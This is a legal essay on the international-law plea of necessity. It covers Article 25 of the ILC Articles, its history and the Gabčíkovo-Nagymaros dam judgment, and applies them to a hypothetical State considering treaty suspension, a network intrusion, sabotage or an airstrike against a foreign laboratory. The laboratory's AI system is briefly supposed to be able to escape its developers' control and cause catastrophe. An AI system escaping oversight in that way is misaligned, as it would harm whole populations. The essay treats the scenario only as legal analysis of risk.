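# The plea of necessity as a legal basis for stopping a dangerous project in another State

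## What the plea of necessity is and which gap it might fill

The plea of necessity is a defence in international law for a State that has broken an obligation and claims that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers also speak of a "state of necessity", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns against confusing with military necessity, a concept from the law of armed conflict. The modern wording is in Article 25 of the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (ILC Articles). The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly created to codify and develop international law, adopted them in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat them as a statement of the law.

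States have pleaded necessity to defend unpaid debts, seized cargoes and abandoned building works. In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), Robert Sloane attributes the growing number of such pleas partly to a growing number of potentially catastrophic threats, among them terrorism, nuclear proliferation, pandemics and global warming. A dangerous project abroad could be another such threat. If a laboratory in one State threatens people in other States, and nobody there intends harm, the usual legal grounds for stopping it may be missing, and necessity may be the only ground left.

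### Obligations, breaches and defences

International lawyers separate primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules are the obligations themselves: to keep a treaty, to refrain from force, to respect another State's territory. Secondary rules determine what follows when a State breaches one of these obligations. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who structured the International Law Commission's project, insisted on this division. The Commission's commentary (International Law Commission, 2001) quotes his explanation that defining a rule is one task, and determining whether a State has violated it, and with what consequence, is another.

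The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, so they are very general. Article 25 applies in the same form to a trade agreement, a fishing convention and a duty under custom (unwritten law formed by what States consistently do in the belief that the law requires it), unless the States concerned have agreed otherwise.

Under Article 2, a State commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The State must then end the breach and repair the injury. A State that causes harm without breaching an obligation incurs no responsibility under the Articles. The International Law Commission notes that it may still owe compensation, but only where a primary rule requires it. This limit matters for hazardous technology because much dangerous work is legal.

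A State that breaches an obligation may still have a defence. The Commission recognised six circumstances precluding wrongfulness: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. When one of them applies, the State has still not done what the obligation required, but the law does not treat this as a wrong.

### A laboratory and four ways of stopping it

Suppose that a laboratory in one State, the host State, is training an AI system. The government of another State, the acting State, believes that the system could escape its developers' control and cause a catastrophe well beyond the host State's borders. The laboratory is private. The host government knows about the project and sees no reason to stop it, and neither of them wishes anyone harm. The acting State considers four measures:

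1. suspending a technology treaty with the host State;
2. entering the project's computer network and interrupting the training, without physical damage;
3. a cyber operation that destroys the hardware;
4. an airstrike.

The first breaks a treaty promise, unless the treaty or the general law of treaties permits suspension. The second plausibly infringes the host State's sovereignty, although States disagree about how far sovereignty protects a network that suffers no damage. The third infringes sovereignty much more clearly and may also count as a use of force. An airstrike on another State's territory is a use of force on any view.

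The acting State needs the plea of necessity only if its measure would otherwise breach an obligation. If it stops selling advanced chips that it never promised to sell, it breaches no obligation to the host State and does not need Article 25.

### Article 25, clause by clause

Under the article, necessity "may not be invoked" as a ground for precluding wrongfulness "unless" the act satisfies two conditions, and a second paragraph adds two bars that apply "in any case". The drafters chose this negative wording because they feared abuse, and *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) quotes the Commission's remark that the plea is "subject to strict limitations". In practice, the acting State starts from a presumption against the plea and has to establish every element for it to succeed.

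The core requirement, in paragraph 1(a), is that the act be "the only way" to "safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril". The acting State must therefore show that a sufficiently weighty interest faced a serious, close and objectively established danger, and that nothing else would have averted it. Its sincere belief about the AI system is not enough. The four measures must also be compared with one another, because the airstrike is not the "only way" if interrupting the training over the network would work.

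Under paragraph 1(b), the act must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the State to which the acting State owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. If the acting State suspended a technology treaty, the host State might lose some trade, whereas an airstrike could kill its people and would also damage an interest that all States share in keeping force out of their relations.

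The first bar, in paragraph 2(a), applies where the obligation itself "excludes the possibility of invoking necessity". The law of armed conflict is the standard example. The ICRC explains that States wrote this law for emergencies, so they can invoke necessity only where one of its rules expressly provides for it. A technology treaty could have a similar effect if its parties had included an emergency procedure and meant it to be exclusive. Manton stresses that a tribunal has to apply such built-in rules before it considers the general plea.

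Paragraph 2(b) denies the plea to a State that "has contributed to the situation of necessity". This could be a problem for an acting State whose companies supplied the laboratory or are competing with it. Article 26 adds a further limit. No circumstance precluding wrongfulness can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that States may not depart from even by agreement.

### Why the other defences may not reach the laboratory

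The six circumstances differ most usefully in what they require of the State on the receiving end.

| Circumstance | What the other State must have done | What the acting State must show | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agreed to the act | It stayed within the terms of the consent | The host State has not agreed |
| Self-defence | Carried out an armed attack (on some views, prepared one that is imminent) | Its response was necessary and proportionate | Nobody is attacking anyone |
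| Countermeasures | Committed an internationally wrongful act | Its non-forcible response aims to bring the other State back into compliance | Available only if the host State has broken an obligation |
| Force majeure | Nothing | An irresistible force or unforeseen event made compliance materially impossible | The acting State could comply and chooses not to |
| Distress | Nothing | A person acting for it had no other reasonable way to save their own life or lives in their care | The danger is to whole populations |
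| Necessity | Nothing | The conditions of Article 25 | Open to argument |

Tribunals around 1900 confused force majeure with necessity. Sloane distinguishes them by whether the State had a choice. A State has none when a storm drives its aircraft into foreign airspace, whereas a State that pleads necessity could have kept its obligation but decided that doing so would be too great a sacrifice. Distress also involves a choice, but a narrow one. Typically, a captain takes a ship into a foreign port without permission because the crew would otherwise drown.

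Countermeasures are the main alternative to necessity here. A countermeasure is a breach of an obligation in response to an earlier breach by the other State, and the acting State might well argue that the other State has committed such a breach. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other States' rights. Lawyers derive from such rulings a duty to take reasonable care over dangerous activities within a State's own territory.

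But the acting State would have to prove that this duty covers the training of an AI system, for which no general treaty sets a standard, and that the host government breached it. The laboratory's conduct alone would not prove a breach, since a private company's acts are not automatically acts of the State. If the acting State misjudged any of this, its countermeasure would be a wrongful act. Even a justified countermeasure cannot lawfully involve force, which rules out the airstrike and perhaps the destruction of hardware.

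The plea of necessity does not require an inquiry into the host State's conduct, so it remains available even if the host government supervised the laboratory carefully and broke no rule. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise first gave the doctrine a legal form, gave the example of a man who may pull down his neighbour's building to stop a fire from spreading. The neighbour has done nothing wrong, but his building is in the fire's path. The laboratory is comparable, except that the danger might start there.

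The plea is uncomfortable because it shifts a loss onto a State that may have done nothing wrong, whereas self-defence and countermeasures are directed at a State that has, at least allegedly, acted wrongfully. This helps explain why Article 25 is so strict.

### From Grotius to the Commission's text

Grotius already limited the right. The person in need first had to try every other means, including appealing to a magistrate and simply asking the owner. He could take nothing from an owner in equal need, and he had to make restitution afterwards if he could. In 1672, Samuel Pufendorf added that the danger must not be the needy person's own fault and that nobody may destroy a more valuable thing to save a less valuable one. Much of Article 25 resembles these restrictions, and Manton traces the arguments of States and tribunals directly back to such writers.

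Few cases followed. During its war with revolutionary France, Britain seized a cargo of food from an American ship, the *Neptune*, and pleaded a shortage at home. It paid the invoice price plus ten per cent. A mixed British and American commission rejected the plea in 1797 and upheld the owners' claim to more. In 1829 Mexico, expecting a Spanish attack, detained a British vessel, the *Chichester*, to keep news from reaching the Spanish squadron. A few years later Portugal took the property of British residents to feed troops putting down an insurgency. In both cases Herbert Jenner, the British government's own legal adviser, thought necessity could permit the measure. The International Law Commission later counted the British destruction of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837 as part of this practice, though lawyers more often cite it for self-defence.

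Necessity acquired its bad name in August 1914, when Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality it had a treaty duty to respect, and the German Chancellor declared that necessity knows no law. The Commission calls this the "classic case" of abuse. Manton argues that the episode has little to do with the legal doctrine, which for Grotius and his successors consisted largely of conditions. In Manton's account, governments of that period used the word to make armed interventions politically respectable, without accepting any conditions or review. The distinction is fair as intellectual history, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a government that wants to abuse the plea will also claim to have met the conditions.

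When the Commission took up the subject, Ago tried to separate necessity from its old basis in a State's right of self-preservation. He wrote in a 1980 report that the two concepts were "in no way identical". The Commission adopted draft Article 33 on that understanding the same year, and the present Article 25 is in substance the same provision.

Not everyone accepted the draft article on necessity. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal heard a dispute between New Zealand and France over two French agents who had helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. France had removed them early from their agreed confinement on a Pacific island. France did not rely on necessity, but the tribunal, in passing, called the draft article controversial and wrote that it "allegedly" authorised unlawful action.

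Seven years later the International Court of Justice accepted the plea as part of customary international law, and in 2001 the Commission adopted the final Articles. The Commission did not ask for a treaty straight away because, according to Sloane, it judged some of the articles too contentious to attract enough agreement and preferred a period of reflection. The General Assembly took note of the Articles in a resolution of 12 December 2001 and commended them to governments, in language that Tams (2002) describes as matter-of-fact.

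### Did the Commission record the law or make it?

The International Law Commission has a mandate both to codify existing custom and to propose improvements, which international lawyers call progressive development. Its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) opens by acknowledging that the text mixes the two, but does not label each article as one or the other. Sloane considers Article 25 largely progressive development.

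He first argues that the International Court and the Commission relied on each other to support the plea, and that neither proved it was custom. When the Court endorsed the plea in 1997, the only authority it cited was the Commission's draft, and it did not examine what States had done. In 2001 the Commission relied on the Court's statement to support the final article.

Sloane examines the incidents in the Commission's commentary and finds a narrower rule in them. The early ones all concern security, and Jenner's reason in 1829 was that a nation's "first and paramount duty" is self-preservation. The financial cases apply the same test. The Ottoman Empire paid Russia a war indemnity late and resisted a claim for interest on the ground that insurrections and wars had ruined its finances. In 1912 a tribunal accepted that the difficulties were extremely serious but rejected the defence, because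 paying some six million francs would not have endangered the Empire's existence. Sloane suggests that the Empire might well have won under Article 25, because a State's solvency could count as an essential interest and a delay in receiving interest would hardly have impaired an essential interest of Russia.

The Commission's best evidence comes from a 1939 dispute over Greek railway debts to a Belgian company. Counsel for Belgium remarked that his government would "no doubt" agree in principle that a State need not pay a debt if payment would jeopardise its essential public services, which is a lower threshold than survival. Sloane answers that Greece itself had told the court that the State's existence was at stake, and that the judges treated Greece's capacity to pay as outside the case. In his view, the environmental incidents, mostly at sea, help the Commission even less, because the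 governments involved either used "necessary" in its everyday sense or offered no legal argument. He found no international tribunal that had upheld a plea of necessity on the merits before the twenty-first century.

The Commission concludes in its commentary that practice and judicial decisions "on balance" support the plea "under certain very limited conditions". It counts the failed pleas as support, because a tribunal that rejects necessity on the ground that the danger was too small has assumed that a greater danger would have sufficed. Sloane grants that a rejection can confirm a rule in this way, but he points out that the rule these rejections confirm is the one that protects a State's existence. The Commission and Sloane therefore agree that custom contained some plea of necessity but disagree about how wide it was.

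Sloane's other main claim is that Article 25 introduced the weighing of one State's interests against another's. He argues that the older doctrine let a State facing extinction act whatever the harm to others, while the Commission's version resembles the criminal-law defence of choosing the lesser evil. This history seems oversimplified, because some comparison of interests was part of the doctrine from early on, even if nineteenth-century governments seldom mentioned it. Grotius denied the right of necessity against an owner in equal need, and Vattel, an influential eighteenth-century Swiss writer, applied the same limit to States. Pufendorf compared the value of the things saved and destroyed, although he was writing about necessity in general, not States in particular. Manton concedes that tribunals have mostly assumed the plea's customary status without establishing it, but after his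 own review of the evidence he concludes that necessity is "solidly grounded" in custom. He describes it as a safety valve that preserves the law by making it flexible in an emergency.

The importance of this for the laboratory depends on what the acting State fears. If it fears that the AI system could destroy it along with everyone else, it alleges a threat to its existence, and even Sloane's narrow rule would cover the claim if the facts supported it. A State that feared the collapse of its payment system or power grid would have to rely on the broader words "essential interest", the part of Article 25 with the least support in older practice. Since 2001, however, most tribunals have accepted the article as written, so a State that pleaded necessity today would have to argue within its terms.

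## The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment

The best-known application of the conditions for necessity is the International Court of Justice's judgment in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had stopped work on its joint project with Czechoslovakia because it feared for its drinking water and wetlands, and it pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Nobody had meant any harm. Hungary lost, although the Court accepted that the plea exists and that a State may use it to protect nature.

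### The dams and Hungary's change of mind

On 16 September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to dam the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted electricity, easier navigation and protection from floods, and agreed to share the costs and the power equally. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would hold the river in a 60-square-kilometre reservoir, and a canal through Czechoslovak territory would carry the water to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. More than 100 kilometres downstream, Hungary would build a second dam, with a smaller power station, at Nagymaros.

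The second dam, at Nagymaros, was planned mainly because of how the first power station, at Gabčíkovo, would run. In "peak mode", the operators at Gabčíkovo would store river water and release it through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. The water level downstream would then rise and fall every day, and the Nagymaros dam would even this out. The governments never settled the final operating rules, which later counted against Hungary.

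Work began in 1978. In 1983 Hungary asked for a slower schedule, mainly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 it obtained a faster one. On 13 May 1989 the Hungarian government gave in to intense criticism at home and suspended the works at Nagymaros until scientists had completed further studies. In July it also suspended work at Dunakiliti, and on 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros. By then the upper sector was nearly finished, but at Nagymaros the builders had put up only dykes and a coffer-dam, a temporary wall that keeps water off a construction site.

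Hungary described two sets of dangers. In the upper sector, the planners had reserved as little as 50 cubic metres of water per second for the old riverbed. This was 2 to 3 per cent of the average flow, along 41 kilometres of river, according to *Buds to Blossom Later* by Nagy (2022), one of Hungary's counsel in the case. Hungary expected the groundwater under the Szigetköz, a wetland between two arms of the Danube, to fall and deteriorate, and the plants and animals there to die out. At Nagymaros, Hungary was concerned about the water supply of Budapest, two-thirds of which came from wells beside the river and was filtered by the riverbed gravel. It argued that the dam would cause silting upstream and erosion downstream, reducing both the amount and the quality of the water from the wells.

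Slovakia inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the project when the country split in 1993. It did not deny that the project could cause ecological problems, but it called Hungary's account exaggerated and said that engineers could solve most of the problems. It also pointed out that the two governments had never agreed on how to run Gabčíkovo in peak mode, and that Hungary's fears concerned only extreme operating conditions.

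Hungary tried to bring the dispute to the International Court of Justice alone in October 1992, but it acknowledged that the Court had no jurisdiction without the other State's consent. In April 1993 the two States agreed to submit the dispute jointly, and the Court gave judgment on 25 September 1997, eight years after the conduct in question.

### Necessity as a rule of custom

Hungary first argued that it had suspended some works but never the treaty itself. The Court disagreed, because without those works the States could not complete a system that the treaty called "single and indivisible". It added that Hungary, by pleading necessity, had implied that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful. It also noted that Hungary accepted a duty to compensate its partner in any event.

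Both States accepted the International Law Commission's 1980 draft Article 33 as the test. The draft is narrower than the present Article 25 in one respect that matters for the laboratory, because it protected only an essential interest "of the State". Article 25 omits these words, which makes it easier for a State to claim that it is protecting other people as well as its own. The draft required the acting State to spare the essential interests only of the State to which it owed the obligation. The Commission later added the essential interests of the international community as a whole.

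The International Court of Justice held that customary international law recognises the plea of necessity only on an exceptional basis, and that a State must meet all of its conditions. It also held that the State pleading necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met them, so Hungary's conviction that the dams were dangerous was not enough to establish the plea.

On the first condition, the judges had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for the region's natural environment related to an essential interest. They relied on the Commission's view that such an interest need not involve the State's existence, and that governments had come to regard the ecological balance as essential mainly in the previous two decades. Hungary would have failed this condition under the survival test that Sloane found in the older precedents, since nobody suggested that the dams threatened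 its survival.

### A peril that is certain, though distant

Hungary did not meet the second condition, which requires a grave and imminent peril. The Court accepted that a peril is a risk of damage, so a State need not wait until its wells are polluted. But the State must establish that the risk exists from the evidence available at the time. Neither serious uncertainty about a project's effects nor "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is enough. The Court equated imminence with immediacy or proximity and held that it requires far more than a possibility.

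A requirement of immediacy alone would make the plea useless against slow damage such as groundwater pollution. The Court therefore accepted that a long-term peril can be imminent once the State establishes that its distance in time does not make it "any less certain and inevitable".

Suppose that engineers had proved in 1989 that the reservoir would ruin the groundwater by 2020. The peril would have been imminent in 1989 even though the damage was three decades away, and Hungary would not have had to wait. If the engineers had found only a one-in-three chance of the same damage, the rule would not have helped Hungary. Under the rule, the harm need not be close in time, but it must be nearly certain. "Inevitable" must mean that the harm would follow if the State kept its obligation, since the plea exists to let a State prevent the harm.

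The judgment is less clear about how certain the peril must be. A few paragraphs later the judges wrote that Hungary's peril was not "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'", a standard that sounds less demanding than "certain and inevitable". They did not explain the difference, which could decide a case about an AI system because experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

The judges found that the dangers from the reservoir upstream of Nagymaros were mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain, because they depended on how far the operators would use peak mode. The threat to Budapest's wells downstream looked more serious and more pressing. But before 1980, dredgers extracting building materials had already deepened the riverbed there to the depth the treaty required. Much of the damage Hungary feared had thus happened years earlier, and the project was not its only cause.

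Hungary's own evidence weakened its plea of necessity at Gabčíkovo. Hungary acknowledged that the damage would come mainly from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. In June 1989, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the works were completed, and that "the environmental impacts cannot be evaluated" on the existing data. It considered the risk of building as planned unacceptable, but conceded that it could not say the harm would certainly occur. Such advice might well lead a cautious government to stop building, but the International Court of Justice took it to show that no peril had been established.

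### Cheaper promises and costlier remedies

That was enough to reject the plea, but the Court also found that Hungary had other means of responding. At Nagymaros it could have regularly discharged gravel into the river to offset the erosion, or treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. Treatment would clearly have cost more, but the Court held that this was not decisive, so a State cannot claim that a breach was its only means just because the alternatives are expensive.

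In the upper sector, Hungary could have built works to regulate the flow into the old riverbed and the side-arms, because the Dunakiliti dam stood on its territory. Article 14 of the treaty also allowed either State to take more water than planned if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity. In negotiations in October 1989, Czechoslovakia offered to limit or even exclude peak mode and to extend the Nagymaros deadlines by 15 months so that Hungary could study the ecological questions. In return, Hungary would have to start preparing at once to close the river at Dunakiliti, the step it most wanted to postpone. The judges nevertheless thought that the talks might have led to a revised project without any need to abandon it.

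The Court added that the plea would have failed even if Hungary had proved a state of necessity, because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies and presumably knew what they contained. It had then asked for the work to be slowed down, later asked for it to be sped up, and finally stopped. This is the least persuasive part of the Court's reasoning. Hungary's changes of course were inconsistent, but they did not make the dams any more dangerous. If signing the treaty counted as helping to bring about the necessity, almost any State that pleads necessity against its own treaty could lose on the same ground. The Court had already rejected the plea for other reasons, so its decision did not depend on this one.

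The judges found against Hungary on the other conditions for necessity, so they saw no need to decide whether it had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. The case therefore does not show how to weigh one State's interests against another's.

### Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river

Czechoslovakia responded with its own scheme, which the parties called Variant C. In November 1991 it began building a dam upstream of Dunakiliti at Čunovo, where both banks lay in its territory. In October 1992 it closed the river there and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water through the canal to Gabčíkovo.

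The International Court of Justice held that the diversion also broke the treaty. Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint operation with shared benefits, and Czechoslovakia now ran the system alone for its own benefit. Slovakia argued in the alternative that Variant C was a justified countermeasure. The measure easily met the first requirements, because Hungary had committed a wrongful act, the measure was directed at Hungary, and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. The defence failed because a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, and Czechoslovakia had responded to the loss of some construction works by taking control of a shared river and depriving Hungary of its fair share of the water.

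The judges also distinguished the breach from the preparations for it. Czechoslovakia committed no wrong while it was only building on its own land and could still abandon the scheme. The breach began when it dammed the Danube. By the same logic, a State that only develops the means to disrupt a foreign laboratory has probably not yet broken any obligation.

Hungary had meanwhile declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, again relying on necessity. The Court held that necessity can excuse a State for not performing a treaty but cannot end it. It found that the treaty was still in force and that both States had broken it. It told them to negotiate a solution that took account of current environmental standards. By 1997 neither State wanted peak mode any more, so there was no longer any point in building the dam at Nagymaros. According to Nagy, Variant C was still operating in 2022, with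 Slovakia in full control.

### The missing principle of precaution

Hungary had also invoked the precautionary principle. In the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Nagy shows that the two sides had moved closer on the principle by the end of the hearings. Counsel for Slovakia conceded it in the abstract but denied that Hungary had shown a credible threat. The judges nevertheless interpreted "peril" and "imminent" without using it. James Crawford, who had also argued for Hungary, later called it "all the more surprising" that they had avoided a principle whose content the parties did not dispute.

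Nagy objects that the doubt about the reservoir at Nagymaros concerned how the governments would choose to run the system. If they had run it as originally planned, he argues, the harm would have been certain. He also argues that the judges contradicted themselves by declaring it unnecessary to decide whose science was better founded, yet finding that the evidence did not establish a grave peril at the reservoir, without explaining how they had assessed that evidence.

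The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because Hungary had to prove its case. The Court could find Hungary's claim unproven without finding the opposite true, especially since Hungary's own academy had said that nobody could yet evaluate the effects. The point about peak mode is a fair criticism of what the judges wrote on imminence, but it would hardly have saved the plea, because the parties can avoid a danger that depends on operating rules by agreeing on different rules.

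The best defence of the judgment on precaution starts with its timing. The Court had to decide whether Hungary could lawfully stop work in 1989, three years before the Rio Declaration. Nagy himself traces the demand for precaution only to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and in its written reply Hungary claimed no more than "strong evidence" of the principle's "emerging acceptance". Lawyers also disagreed about how great a risk triggers the principle, whether costs matter, whether it shifts the burden of proof, and whether it requires a State to stop an activity or only to investigate. Nagy replies that most of these doubts were irrelevant on the Danube, because Hungary wanted to reduce the uncertainty, not to abandon the project. That describes the suspension of May 1989 well, but by the end of October Hungary had abandoned Nagymaros.

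The precautionary principle is a reason to act early against a danger, but it does not settle whether a State may break its obligations to another State in order to do so. If scientific uncertainty were enough for a plea of necessity, a State could escape almost any treaty about a hazardous activity by pointing to gaps in the research, which nearly always exist.

The judgment is harder to defend where it treats Hungary's suspension and abandonment of the works as a single course of conduct. The International Court of Justice did not consider whether a short pause for research might be excusable even though a final withdrawal was not. Such a pause is the measure that precaution most obviously supports, and it burdens the other State least.

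Judge Weeramantry, the Court's Vice-President, argued in a separate opinion, which Nagy quotes, that any treaty likely to affect the environment significantly should be read as including a duty to assess that impact and to keep monitoring it once the works are in operation. This approach requires the States that build a project to investigate its dangers, so the plea of necessity does not have to be extended to dangers they have failed to investigate.

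The full Court moved in this direction later. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, it held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. In 2015 it extended this requirement beyond industrial activities. It has been much more reserved about the precautionary principle. Nagy found that by 2022 the Court had never relied on the principle in its own findings, and in the pulp mill case the Court said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. It is doubtful that the duty of assessment extends to the training of AI systems, because it developed for environmental harm. If it did, a host State that ignored it could face countermeasures.

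### From the Danube to the laboratory

Hungary stopped its own work on its own territory. It did not act inside Czechoslovakia, and the case did not involve the use of force. The Court did not include the draft's exception for peremptory norms among the conditions relevant to the case. The judgment is therefore close authority for only the first of the four measures open to the acting State, the suspension of a technology treaty. Under the judgment, the plea is available in principle for such a breach, but a sincere fear is not enough to establish it, even if respectable scientists share that fear.

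The acting State could be in a stronger position than Hungary in two respects. It never agreed to the laboratory, so nobody could say that it had accepted the danger. It may also have fewer alternatives. Hungary controlled a dam, owned half of the main works and had a partner willing to discuss changes, whereas a government concerned about a private laboratory abroad may have nothing it can adjust and nobody willing to negotiate.

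The acting State would find it harder than Hungary did to prove the peril. Hungary had the plans, years of measurements and a national academy studying a river on its own border, and it still could not establish the peril. The acting State would have to show what a system might do while the laboratory kept most of the evidence. Hungary's partner lost money, electricity and time because Hungary failed to build its share of the works, but a State that broke into a foreign network or destroyed hardware would have to justify an active intrusion. The 1997 judgment does not indicate how much harm to the host State the plea could excuse.

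## Grave and imminent peril when experts disagree

A State that pleads necessity has to show what essential interest it was protecting and what threatened that interest. The first is easy to show for a laboratory that might cause a catastrophe. An interest is essential if, in all the circumstances, it is important enough for a State to break an obligation in order to protect it. The International Law Commission declined to list such interests in advance, but its commentary gives examples that governments have relied on, including the existence of the State and its people, the safety of a civilian population, and the environment. The interest may also belong to the international community as a whole.

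The survival of a population would qualify as an essential interest on any of these grounds. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice explained why nature matters to States by quoting its earlier opinion on nuclear weapons, which linked the environment to "the very health of human beings, including generations unborn". If groundwater is an essential interest because people depend on it, their survival must be one too. The mention of unborn generations could help a State that fears harm decades after the project. The host State would therefore have little reason to dispute the interest, and the parties would argue about the peril instead.

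### How much uncertainty the Commission allows

The Commission's commentary seems to demand firm proof of the peril while also allowing for doubt about it. Paragraph 15 requires the peril to be proximate and "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible". Paragraph 16 repeats the point and excludes a peril that is only "contingent", but it accepts that in disputes about conservation or the safety of large structures, informed experts may disagree about whether there is a peril at all and how grave or imminent it is. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because the plea concerns harm that has not happened yet. That uncertainty does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time "clearly established" the peril.

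Separating disagreement about the facts from agreement about the odds makes the two paragraphs easier to reconcile. Suppose ten experts assess a project. In one case, nine are sure it is safe and the tenth is sure it will end in disaster. In another, all ten agree that the chance of disaster is 10%. The average estimate is 10% in both cases, but the acting State's position is quite different.

In the first version, the acting State can still win by proving that the tenth expert is right, perhaps because she alone has tested the system. Under paragraph 16, a tribunal should not reject the plea merely because the other nine disagree with her. In the second version, the experts all agree on the 10% chance, so the acting State can prove it, but the disaster will still probably not happen. A tribunal would then have to decide whether a proven chance is enough. The commentary does not settle this,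 although the word "contingent" suggests that a chance is not enough.

The reference to evidence available "at the time" means that the peril is assessed as of the date the State acted. It seems to follow that a State keeps its defence if strong evidence later turns out to be wrong, but has no defence if it guesses correctly on weak evidence.

The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration is a useful comparison, although it concerned distress, not necessity. France had removed one of its two agents from the Pacific island for medical treatment. His health was in danger, though perhaps not his life, and the Commission's commentary says only that the danger "might have been imminent". A majority of the tribunal nevertheless accepted the plea for his removal. A New Zealand physician who examined him afterwards did not deny the danger. The tribunal rejected the plea for the second agent, who was pregnant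 and whose father was dying, because her life was never threatened and there were excellent medical facilities nearby. Distress is a more flexible defence than necessity, so the case does not lower the standard in Article 25, but it suggests that the acting State's plea is much stronger if an expert from the other side confirms the danger.

### A 10% chance of a million deaths

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that every competent expert agrees that a project in the host State has a 10% chance of killing one million people in the acting State, and a 90% chance of harming nobody. The expected loss, which is the average number of deaths one would see over many such projects, is:

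0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 lives

Article 25 does not require this figure, though a safety regulator might well base its decision on it. Under the article, the peril must be both grave and imminent. The International Court of Justice assessed these conditions separately. It left open how grave the dangers on the Danube might have been, and found that they were in any case too uncertain to be imminent. On this approach, a larger harm does not make up for a lower probability.

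The standard of a "certain and inevitable" peril has strange consequences. Another project that is certain to kill 1,000 people would clearly meet it, while the first project does not, even though the first project's expected loss is a hundred times greater. If the acting State could stop only one of them, it would save far more lives on average by stopping the first, but the plea would be much easier to establish for the second.

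The problem gets worse when there are many projects. Suppose that ten States each host one project with a 10% risk, and that the risks are independent of each other. The chance that at least one project ends in catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

With 22 such projects, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is about 90%. But the acting State has to justify its measure to each host State separately, and each can truthfully reply that its own project will probably do no harm.

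There is nevertheless a good reason not to replace the legal test with a calculation of expected loss. If expected loss alone decided the matter, the plea would be easiest to make for the largest imaginable disasters, however weak the evidence for them. If a government believes that a project has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 800,000 lives, eight times as high as in the first example. Yet hardly anyone could verify such a small probability or distinguish it from one in a million.

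### Is the peril the catastrophe or the exposure to it?

Whether a peril is "certain and inevitable" depends largely on how the acting State defines it. A 10% chance that a million people will die is far from certain. But if the State defines the peril as the exposure of a million people to a 10% chance of death, that exposure is certain as soon as the project starts.

Nagy argues for something like the second description. He points out that the judgment requires only a peril that is certain, not material damage, so he reasons that the certainty must attach to a risk of damage. He adds that Leslie-Anne Duvic-Paoli, who has also written about the judgment, interprets the relevant passages in the same way.

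Ordinary language supports him. If someone is forced to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, we would say that he is in grave danger even before we know which chamber holds the bullet.

The purpose of the plea also supports this description. The International Court of Justice tested Hungary's case against the maxim *summum jus summa injuria*, which means roughly that the strictest application of the law can be the greatest injustice, and found that keeping the treaty would not have led to such a result. An injustice is much easier to see if a State has to leave a million people exposed to a 10% risk of death to keep a promise about technology exports. Manton writes of necessity in general that international law "must sometimes bend so that it does not break", and his point fits this case well.

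To argue that the peril is imminent, the acting State could cite Russia's 1893 ban on sealing in an area of the high seas, which was meant to save a herd of fur seals from extermination. The Russian foreign minister justified the urgency by pointing to the approaching hunting season. The season was certain to start soon, whereas the extinction of the herd would presumably have taken longer and depended on how many seals the hunters killed. By analogy, the start of a training run could count as the imminent event even if the harm would come later. The analogy is helpful but not strong, since Sloane has doubts about the legal value of such incidents.

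The wording of the judgment is a serious obstacle to this argument. It requires "the realization of that peril" to be "certain and inevitable", and a risk is realised when the harm occurs, not when people become exposed to it. The Commission's commentary uses "peril" in the same way when it says that the peril "will not yet have occurred", which would make no sense if the peril were an exposure that already exists. Nagy is right that the judges required no actual damage at the time of the breach, but they did require that the damage was bound to follow.

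The practical objection to the second description is that it would make every risky industry a peril. A chemical plant, a reservoir or an airport near a border certainly exposes the neighbours to some chance of death. Slovakia similarly complained that Hungary's view of environmental law would make it impossible to build any dam on an international river. Nagy answers that Hungary never objected to the use of the river as such, only to an environmentally unsound project. This describes Hungary's position fairly, but it does not answer the objection about risky industries in general.

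A better reply is that the peril must also be grave. If a chemical plant had a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss would be 0.01 deaths per year, which nobody would call grave. An expected loss of 100,000 lives is clearly different. The gravity requirement could therefore rule out the plea against ordinary industry while still allowing it against exceptional projects.

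But "grave" would then have to cover both the size of the harm and its probability, and the difficulty with tiny probabilities of extinction would return. To be workable, the second description would need a minimum probability, supported by evidence about the particular project. Neither Article 25 nor the 1997 judgment sets one. A tribunal could develop a threshold case by case, as courts do with words such as "serious" and "reasonable", and the judgment's looser phrase "sufficiently certain" gives it some room to do so.

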